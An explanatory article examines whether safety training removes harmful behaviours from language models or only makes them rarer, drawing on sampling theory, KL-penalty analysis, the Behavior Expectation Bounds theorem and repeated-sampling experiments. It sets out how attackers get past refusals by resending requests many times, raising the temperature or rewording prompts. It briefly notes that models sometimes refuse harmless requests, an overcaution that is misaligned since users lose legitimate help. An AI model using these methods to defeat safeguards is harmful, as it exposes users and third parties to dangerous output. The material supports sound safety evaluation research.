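# Does safety training remove unwanted behaviors from language models, or only make them rarer?

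## What safety training changes and what counts as removing a behavior

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The result is called the base model. Pretraining text includes harmful material, and nothing in this stage teaches the model to refuse requests. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to avoid other unwanted behavior, such as deceiving users. But a model that refuses a given request 9,999 times in 10,000 still complies once. Whether to describe such a model as having lost the behavior or as showing it less often depends on how a model produces its responses and on what "lost" means.

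### How a model chooses its words

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

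where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, applies the formula to a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each representing a possible next action by a customer-service program. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

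| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the most likely token. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Under greedy decoding, the same request gives nearly the same answer each time. Answers can still differ because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, rounding and the way a provider batches requests together can shift the tokens' scores slightly.

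When a model draws each token at random from its full distribution, it can pick an implausible one, and everything after that builds on the mistake. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A response of 500 tokens is then almost certain to include at least one. Many systems therefore truncate the distribution. The usual method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero, and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept.

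For the tokens in the table above, a top-p threshold of 0.95 deletes "deny request" at temperature 1, cutting its probability from 1.9% to zero, because the three leading tokens already hold about 98%. At temperature 0.5, it also deletes "ask for clarification". At temperature 2, the three leading tokens hold only 92%, so all four tokens survive. The model's scores are the same in each case, so whether the rare action is possible depends on settings outside the model. Top-p can also delete sensible words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which puts 96% on "is" after the words "My name". A threshold of 0.95 therefore rules out "was".

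Commercial services often restrict these settings. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* says that requests to this Anthropic model must leave temperature unset or set it to 1.0, and must leave the top-p threshold unset or set it to 0.99. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if a request sets either parameter. OpenAI has had a similar restriction. An error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* gives 1 as the only temperature that the model in question supports. A customer who cannot request greedy decoding gets a new random draw with every request.

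### What safety training does to the probabilities

Safety training usually combines two techniques. In supervised tuning, developers collect requests and the responses they want, many of them refusals, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model writes its own responses, people or another model rate them, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. Both techniques change the probabilities of responses, and neither includes a step that finds a piece of knowledge in the weights and deletes it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no clean way to do that, because a model does not store its training data as separate entries the way a database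 does.

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the request asks. In a commercial product, refusals can come from parts other than the model. According to AWS, Claude Fable 5.1 comes with separate classifiers that block some requests on cybersecurity and the life sciences, and the customer receives these blocks labeled as refusals. A test that counts these blocks measures the whole product, so a tester who wants to know what safety training did to the model has to separate them from the model's own refusals.

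Researchers who sample thousands of responses cannot read them all, so they use a judge, a program (usually another model) that classifies each response as harmful or not. Some judges give a yes or no. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses one that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. The choice of threshold affects the measured rate. The judge's mistakes also affect it, and they matter more as the behavior gets rarer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would make a model that never misbehaves look as if it misbehaved once in 10,000 attempts.

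### From one attempt to many

An attempt is one request and the one response it draws. Suppose a response to some request shows the unwanted behavior with probability $p$, the per-attempt probability. The chance that an attempt fails to produce it is $1 - p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that $N$ of them all fail is $(1 - p)$ multiplied by itself $N$ times, and the chance of at least one success is whatever is left over:

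$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.0001$, or one in 10,000, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | about 9.5% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |

The last figure is below 100% because 10,000 attempts at one in 10,000 produce one success only on average. Some runs of 10,000 produce two or three successes, and 37% produce none. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues mistakenly treat the average number of harmful outputs as the chance of seeing at least one. The two are nearly equal when $N$ times $p$ is small, but they diverge as that product approaches 1. An attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success at this $p$.

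Attempts are nearly independent when each one starts a fresh conversation and the model samples randomly. Under greedy decoding, repeating a request almost always produces the same response, so 10,000 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one unless the attacker rewords the request each time. Attempts within a single long conversation are also not independent, because each response becomes part of the text that shapes the next.

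Researchers usually test a set of harmful requests and report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an attempt as one independent run of the whole process, from the wording of the request through the model's response to the judge's verdict. An attack success rate quoted without a number generally means ASR@1, one attempt per request. Substituting ASR@1 for $p$ in the formula above does not give ASR@N, because some requests succeed far more easily than others.

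### What "removed" can mean

In the strictest sense, removing a behavior means making its probability exactly zero. Without truncation, no model meets this standard, because the softmax formula raises $e$ to the power of each token's score, and $e$ to any finite power is greater than zero. (Computer arithmetic can round a very small number down to zero, but that is only a rounding error.) The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and a product of positive numbers is positive. Training can lower a token's score, and once the token is rare, each further drop of about 2.3 makes it roughly ten times rarer, but its probability would reach zero only if the score were minus infinity.

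A language model assigns some probability to every possible text, including texts unrelated to anything it learned. A model trained only on cookbooks would still assign an extremely small probability to the code of a working computer virus. Zero probability is therefore a poor test of whether training removed a behavior, because even a model that never had the behavior would fail it.

Top-p does set some token probabilities to exactly zero, but this is not enough to meet the strict standard. If refusing words hold 99.5% of the probability at the start of a response, a threshold of 0.99 can delete every compliant opening. That zero applies only to one position in one response to one request, and rewording the request changes all the scores. A rare response also may not contain any rare tokens. For example, a harmful response might depend on eight choices in a row, each with a 30% probability.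 The whole path has a probability of about 0.00007, but top-p at 0.95 cuts none of its steps, because the tokens ranked above each of them hold at most 70%. Anyone with the model's weights can also switch truncation off.

A more useful definition counts a behavior as removed when its probability is no higher than the never-trained baseline, the rate at which a comparable model without the relevant training produces it. On a four-option question about a dangerous fact, the baseline is around 25%, so a model that had lost the fact would still answer correctly about a quarter of the time by guessing. The idea comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular data. The "gold standard" in that field is to train a new model from scratch without the data. Bogen and colleagues stress that even this model may produce something close to the excluded data, because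 models generalize. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw a figure much like him.

Comparison with the baseline is the right way to test whether any of the behavior is left, but it is hard to carry out. Retraining a large model is expensive, and it is hard to say what a model that never learned to deceive, or to comply with harmful requests, would be like. The base model is not a substitute, because its pretraining data usually included the harmful material. Comparing a model before and after safety training therefore shows how far the probability of the behavior fell, but not how much further it could have fallen. Perhaps for these reasons, many methods aim for less than removal. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), researchers often settle for suppression, which keeps learned knowledge out of the model's outputs, because they cannot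 guarantee full and irreversible erasure.

In the third, practical sense, a behavior is removed when its probability is too low to matter over a stated number of attempts. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the per-attempt probability must be below 1% for a single attempt, about one in 100,000 for a thousand attempts, and about one in a million for ten thousand. The number of attempts has to be stated because the same model can meet the standard at one number and fail it at a larger one. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses to each request, they got harmful responses to many requests that the same models had handled safely under greedy decoding.

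A behavior can count as removed by the practical standard but not by the baseline standard. Suppose a model shows a behavior once in ten million attempts, while a counterpart never trained on it would show it once in a trillion. The behavior has plainly left a trace in the weights, but someone with a thousand attempts has only a 0.01% chance of seeing it. The reverse can happen with the four-option question. A model that has entirely lost the fact will, if it guesses afresh each time, name the right option at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time, though this helps only an attacker who can tell which answer is right. Since nobody can reach zero, the real dispute is whether safety training brings a behavior down to the level of a model that never learned it and, if not, whether it makes the behavior rare enough for the number of attempts that people will actually make.

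### Attackers and ordinary use

That number comes from two different situations. In one, an attacker who wants the harmful output chooses a request, repeats or rewords it as often as time and money allow, discards the refusals and keeps the one response that works. The relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts, where $N$ is the number of attempts the attacker can make.

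In the other, nobody is looking for anything. A great many people send different requests, each with its own small probability of a bad response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one bad response among $n$ such requests as

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each request. At the size of a popular service the result is practically 1 for any behavior that is not fantastically rare, and the more informative figure is how many bad responses to expect. Developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of requests, Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models handle billions a day. A behavior that turns up on average once in a million requests has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. In a service that answers a billion requests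 a day, it appears about a thousand times daily.

A rare bad response can reach a user who did not ask for it and may not recognize it, such as a patient who gets dangerous advice about a dose. The response can also be an action if the model is running as an agent with access to someone's files or accounts. Providers can hold back a persistent attacker by limiting requests or closing the account, but neither measure helps a patient who gets the bad response to a single ordinary request.

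## Theory: why training of this kind lowers probabilities without reaching zero

In reinforcement learning from feedback, a reward model typically gives each response a score (the reward) meant to match human judgments. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts from the one they started with. This penalty makes it possible to calculate the ideal result of training and how much harmful behavior it would still contain.

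### The optimum under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why developers need the penalty. A model trained for reward alone would do best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a handful if several tie. Its writing would become repetitive and less fluent. The penalty prevents this by lowering the model's score as it moves further from the starting model. The starting model has usually already had supervised tuning (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), but the calculation is the same for a base model.

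Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to some request, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $r(y)$ the reward. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

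$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression under the fraction is positive for every response the starting model could give, but it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into a proper distribution:

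$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting $Z\pi^*(y)$ back into the sum gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model $\pi$. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) proves the result this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Korbak and colleagues derive the same result by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

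The ideal trained model is therefore the starting model with each probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. An exponential is never zero, so every response that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, prove more generally that any training that multiplies the probabilities of harmful responses by positive factors leaves their total above zero. But their theorem puts no lower limit on the factors, which could be one half or one in a trillion.

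### How large the reduction is

Suppose that all safe responses to a request earn the same reward and all harmful ones earn $\Delta$ less. Dividing the harmful total by the safe total cancels $Z$ and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

$$\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{safe}}\ \text{after training} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{safe}}\ \text{before training} \times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

If a base model gives a harmful response 20% of the time, the odds are 0.25. With a reward gap of 2 and $\beta$ at 0.2, the factor is $e^{-10}$, about 4.5 in 100,000. The table gives the results for this and three other values of $\beta$.

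| $\beta$ | Factor | Harmful responses after training | Chance of at least one in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.46% | practically 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 2 in a billion | 5 in 10 billion | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 4 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 10 trillion |

In the last row, someone making a billion attempts a day would need about 1.8 million years for an even chance of one success. The probability is above zero in all four rows, so whether the remaining probability matters depends on how much training lowers it. Because the gap and $\beta$ are in an exponent, modest changes in either change the probability enormously.

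The penalty coefficients researchers use vary just as widely. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained one small model with a coefficient of 0.2 and another with a coefficient of 2. The rewards ran from about −7 to 7 in one case and from about −10 to 10 in the other. For two responses whose rewards differ by 10 points, the formula gives a factor of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at the lower coefficient and about 0.007 at the higher one.

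These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all harmful responses earn the same low reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose it scores one harmful response in 1,000 as if it were safe. The formula then does not suppress those responses relative to safe ones. In the example above, they alone leave a probability of about one in 4,000 that a response is harmful, and lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.05 barely changes it. Once $\beta$ is small, the remaining probability of a harmful response depends mostly on the reward model's mistakes.

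### How real training departs from the formula

*Safety Instincts* (2025) varied $\beta$ in actual safety training, which allows a rough check of the formula. The trained model failed against 6.4% of the test attacks at a $\beta$ of 0.01 and 0.3% at 0.0001, a drop by a factor of about 20. The formula implies a far bigger drop. If the starting model had failed half the time, a failure rate of 6.4% at the higher setting would correspond to less than one in $10^{116}$ at the lower one. Part of the discrepancy may come from the reward, which was based on the model's own confidence, so some harmful responses may have scored as well as refusals. Averaging over many attacks also hides differences between them. Even so, training very likely ended far from the optimum.

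The lowest setting also reduced the model's scores by 5.6 points on a set of reasoning tasks and 3.7 on a coding test. Developers who want a useful model therefore can't simply keep lowering $\beta$ until the harmful responses disappear.

There is reason to expect training to stop short of the optimum on rare behaviors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that the amount by which a model misses the best possible value of $J$ is exactly the penalty coefficient times its KL divergence from the optimum. In the last row of the table, the optimum leaves one harmful response in $10^{18}$. A model that complies once in 100,000 attempts, but otherwise matches the optimum, misses the best value by only about 0.000014, compared with a reward gap of 2. Closing the remaining 13 orders of magnitude would improve the objective by far less than the random variation in training. A model can therefore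 be very close to optimal on average and still produce a rare behavior trillions of times more often than the optimum would.

The formula does not apply to methods without a KL penalty, such as DAPO, a method for training reasoning models that *BFS-PO* (2026) describes. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) reports safety training with $\beta$ set to zero. Without the penalty, the optimum is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, in which every response with less than the maximum reward has zero probability. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the total probability of bad outputs changes over time when the reward contains errors. In this model, the total moves toward 0 or 1 without the penalty, depending on whether the reward favors good or bad outputs on balance. Any $\beta$ above zero holds it at a level in between.

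Dropping the penalty therefore removes the mathematical reason for unwanted outputs to keep a fixed share of probability, though softmax still rules out an exact zero. Dymetman also warns about pushing $\beta$ toward zero when the reward is pass or fail. In theory, the optimum approaches the starting model with its bad outputs removed. Real models usually can't represent that distribution, and training tends to concentrate them on a few acceptable outputs instead.

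### Outputs that training never samples

The KL argument describes where training would end up if it ran perfectly. A separate argument comes from how training gets its information. Most reinforcement learning of language models is on-policy, so the model learns from responses it has just written. Zhao and colleagues point out that such training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only if the model produces that response during training. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so training has fewer to correct.

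Direct pressure on a behavior fades once the behavior is expected to appear less than about once in all the training responses. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sets of 384 puzzles, going through each set eight times and drawing 16 responses per puzzle each time, for a total of 49,152 responses per set. In a safety training run of the same size, a harmful response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about five times. One that occurs once in a million would have about a 5% chance of turning up at all.

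d'Aliberti and colleagues make the fading precise in a simplified model that gives each kind of output its own independent score. If an output has probability $p$, the expected size of the update to its score is at most

$$2B\,p(1-p)$$

where $B$ is a cap on how strongly any one response can count for or against. When $p$ is small, an output that is ten times rarer can get at most a tenth of the push. With only two outputs, one safe and one harmful, $p$ then falls at a rate proportional to $p^2$. One factor of $p$ comes from how seldom the model samples the harmful output, and the other from the fact that a given change in score moves a small probability by a small amount. It follows that $1/p$ grows steadily with the length of training. Getting from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 takes about nine times as much training as getting to one in 1,000 took. This is a law of diminishing returns,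 with no floor in it.

Many current methods make the problem worse by scoring each response against a group of others to the same request. *Why2Speak* (2026) explains that when every response in the group earns the same reward, there is no update. The model therefore learns nothing from a group of 16 refusals that are all scored as "safe". A reward model with finer scores will still produce updates, but they mostly teach the model to prefer better refusals to worse ones.

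Zhao and colleagues tested the argument on a case small enough that they could compute the total probability of bad outputs exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to continue a single phrase with at most two tokens, and counted a continuation as bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut the probability of bad continuations quickly at first and then hardly at all. This run had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the slowdown. A variant called RePULSe, which deliberately samples bad outputs, kept lowering the probability. The two methods had nearly identical average reward, so a developer watching only that measure would not have noticed the difference.

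This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but the setup leaves out most of what might counteract it. With one phrase and two tokens, the model can generalize little from one bad output to another. In a full-size model, the same weights produce every response, so an update that makes the model more likely to refuse one request also affects thousands of similar requests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and a simpler effect. Probabilities add up to 1, so if refusals rise from 99% to 99.9%, the combined probability of all other responses, including those that never came up in training, must fall tenfold.

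The puzzle experiments suggest that such indirect effects can be strong. Each puzzle had several correct answers, all worth the same reward, yet training concentrated the models on fewer of them. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, solved 73 of 128 test problems in Python in more than one way. After one kind of training, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way. d'Aliberti and colleagues also drew 512 responses per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model. The Python problems had several hundred valid answers on average, but the 512 responses contained only between one and four of them. If training can make correct answers this rare, it can presumably do the same to bad answers that it seldom samples. However, an answer that is missing from 512 draws could still have a probability of about 0.6%, and at that rate an attacker with 10,000 attempts would get it about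 60 times.

Developers can also change what the model samples by training on requests that are likely to draw harmful responses, or by raising the temperature. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* raised it gradually during training to keep the responses varied. If the model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, training has many harmful responses to correct. That correction may not generalize to a request that the model complies with once in a million attempts, and neither argument so far can settle how far it does.

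### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Attackers can also change the text that the model responds to, and the best-known theorem on the limits of safety training is about this. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives every sentence a score for some behavior, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and measures a model by the average score of the sentences it writes. It then treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

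$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad component before any prompt is entered, and safety training makes it small. Any distribution can be split in two this way, for example by the sources of the training text, but the theorem also needs two stronger assumptions. First, the average score of $P_-$ must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. Second, the two components must remain distinguishable. In text drawn from $P_-$, each new sentence must be more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, and the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities must average more than some positive number $d$, however long the text already is.

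Given a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component against the good one follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt of $n$ sentences typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds by roughly $e^{dn}$ or more, so a long enough prompt overwhelms any fixed $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues prove that for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the next sentence below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

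$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Because the formula uses the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, making the bad component a million times rarer increases the term in brackets by only about 14. In experiments with Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $d$ at between 5 and 20, so an attacker would need one to three more sentences to offset a millionfold reduction. They estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30, or an $\alpha$ between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the formula then gives prompts of one to seven sentences. In a test, a Llama 2 chat model's behavior shifted after about three sentences, as their fitted values implied.

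These estimates are rough because nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. They measured attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which a single sentence can express. Detailed instructions for something dangerous take many correct sentences in a row, and the theorem as stated covers only the next sentence. They also found that $d$ was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the pretrained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

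The theorem requires a component with a fixed weight that stays bad under every prompt and stays distinguishable at every length. Later summaries tend to drop these assumptions. *Emergence World* (2026), for instance, describes the theorem as covering any behavior that has a positive probability in the base model. But a model can give a harmful sentence a positive probability without containing such a component. Softmax gives every text a positive probability, so on that reading a short prompt could get any model to produce any text.

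The theorem from Wolf and colleagues also doesn't cover repeated sampling. Someone who resends a request leaves the prompt unchanged and relies on the per-attempt probability $p$ for that request. The theorem does not bound $p$ for any particular request, because $\alpha$ describes text written with no prompt. *Mission Impossible* (2024) notes that an attacker who only repeats a request needs $1/p$ attempts on average for each harmful response. Making the response a million times rarer therefore means a million times as many attempts, whereas in the theorem it adds only a few sentences to the prompt.

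Another of the paper's results covers "best-of-n" sampling, in which the defender draws $n$ responses and shows the user the safest. Wolf and colleagues prove that this lengthens the required prompt by only $\log n$ divided by $d$. The result does not apply to an attacker who draws $N$ responses and keeps the most harmful one.

An attacker can combine the two approaches and then needs less of each. Suppose a change of wording raises the per-attempt probability from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. The model's average behavior hardly changes, whereas in the theorem the bad component comes to dominate it. But with 3,000 attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

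## Experiments that put the same request to a model many times

The theory does not specify how likely a particular model is to respond harmfully to a particular request on each attempt. Researchers can estimate this probability by sending the same request many times and counting the harmful responses. The count also shows what someone could get just by repeating a request, without any skill at rewording it.

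### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly worded requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, with nothing added to get around a refusal. The models, whose weights anyone can download, were two Llama models from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Phi-4 from Microsoft and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) Each model answered every request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a total of more than 15 million responses.

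| Model | Harmful response under greedy decoding | At least one harmful response in 10,000 | No harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

A test with one greedy response per request would have found five failures in Llama-3.1-8B. With 10,000 random draws per request, the number is about 230. Part of that increase comes from random sampling itself and would appear even with a single draw. For example, if a model complies with a request 40% of the time at temperature 1, greedy decoding may still produce a refusal every time.

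But most of the increase seems to come from the number of attempts. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues also recorded results after 100 responses to each. At least one response was harmful for 11% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 17% to Qwen2.5-7B and 5% to Phi-4. Most of the failures in the table therefore probably took more than 100 attempts to appear, which suggests that each attempt had a probability of failure somewhere between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

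Probabilities of this size are far above the tiny positive probability that softmax gives to every text. A model that had lost the ability to help with, say, a fraudulent email could produce a coherent and relevant response only by accident, and 10,000 draws are far too few to expect that. So if the judge was right about these responses, safety training made them rarer but left the ability in place.

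The last column of the table shows that Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 257 of the 313 requests, and Phi-4 gave none to almost three quarters of them. If the probability of a harmful response to one of these requests were as high as 3 in 10,000 per attempt, there would be only a 5% chance of 10,000 attempts producing no harmful response. Even at that rate, someone with 100 attempts would have about a 3% chance of getting a harmful response. These counts don't show how far below that rate the true probabilities are, since probabilities of one in 50,000 and one in 50 trillion would both usually produce zero harmful responses. An indirect method called importance sampling puts the probability for one request to Phi-4 at about 5 in a trillion, although that estimate applies only to the exact wording tested.

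Which model was safer also depended on the number of attempts. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. The order reversed after about 1,000 responses per request, and by 10,000 Llama was ten percentage points worse. This can happen because the probability of a harmful response varies from request to request. Qwen apparently had more requests with a fairly high probability, which tend to produce a harmful response within a few attempts, while Llama had more with a low probability, which tend to need many. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also found that safety rankings can change when a test draws many responses instead of one greedy response.

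### Disagreement among five responses

Some requests produce mixed results within a few attempts. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights and drew five responses to each request at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Averaged over the four models, the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label was 7.8% at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1.

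A flip can consist of four refusals and one response that offers a little information with many warnings, so these figures do not measure harmful responses. When Larsen pooled all 20 responses to each request, 24.9% of requests had a flip with three labels, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal. Stability also varied by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label for 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns requests that a model arguably need not refuse.

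Some decisions flipped even under greedy decoding, partly because it does not always produce the same text. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%. The judge's inconsistent labeling also caused some flips. It gave mixed labels to Qwen's responses on nine of the 154 requests where all five were identical.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts someone would need to get a fully compliant response. For requests that drew at least one such response, the median expected number was only two. This figure describes a selected group, about 13% of all pairs of a model and a request, which helps explain why it sounds alarming next to the results of Angell and colleagues. A sample of twenty responses will usually miss a behavior that occurs once in 100 attempts, and almost always miss one that occurs once in 1,000. Larsen's experiment therefore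 finds borderline requests but would miss most of the failures in the earlier table.

### Why higher temperatures weaken refusals

Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing decoding settings can be enough to make safety-trained open models comply with harmful requests.

As a simplified example, suppose the first token of a response decides whether the model refuses. At temperature 1, the refusing token has a probability of 99.9% and the complying token 0.1%, so the odds of refusal are 999 to 1. Doubling the temperature halves the difference between the tokens' scores, which reduces the odds to their square root, about 32 to 1. The complying token then has a probability of about 3%. Someone with 100 attempts would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success at temperature 1 and a 96% chance at temperature 2.

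For some models, the assumption that a response's opening decides whether the model refuses is close to true. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at 91 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

But a real vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point, and a higher temperature raises their combined probability even more. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, with a combined probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, and the refusing token has 99.8%. The last column of the table shows the effect of keeping only the 20 most probable tokens, a form of truncation called top-k.

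| First token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, top 20 tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 99.8% | 23.8% | 96.4% |
| Complying | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Nonsensical | 0.1% | 75.4% | 0.5% |

Without truncation, three quarters of the draws produce nonsense, and the risk is the same at every later token, so the model is very unlikely to produce a whole page of coherent instructions. The top-p method from the first section helps little if the program applies it after the temperature, because it would have to keep more than 8,000 of the nonsensical tokens to reach a threshold of 90%.

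When Howard and colleagues sampled from Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p threshold of 0.9, an automatic check classified 70.5% of the responses as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. They therefore used stricter truncation for that model in their main experiment, which covered seven open models, including some from 2026. For every request that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten responses at each temperature and checked whether any was coherent and not a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one such response to 3.2% of the requests at temperature 1 and 15.6% at temperature 2. For Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, the share rose from 16.9% to 38.2%, and it also rose for the other five models. Some of these requests were harmless ones that the models had refused needlessly, so the share of requests that led to a harmful response must be lower.

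Raising the temperature therefore helps an attacker only as long as the text stays readable. With truncation switched off, Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance (3.0%) at temperature 1, where decisions also flipped most often. Larsen suspects that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance.

### The judge's mistakes accumulate too

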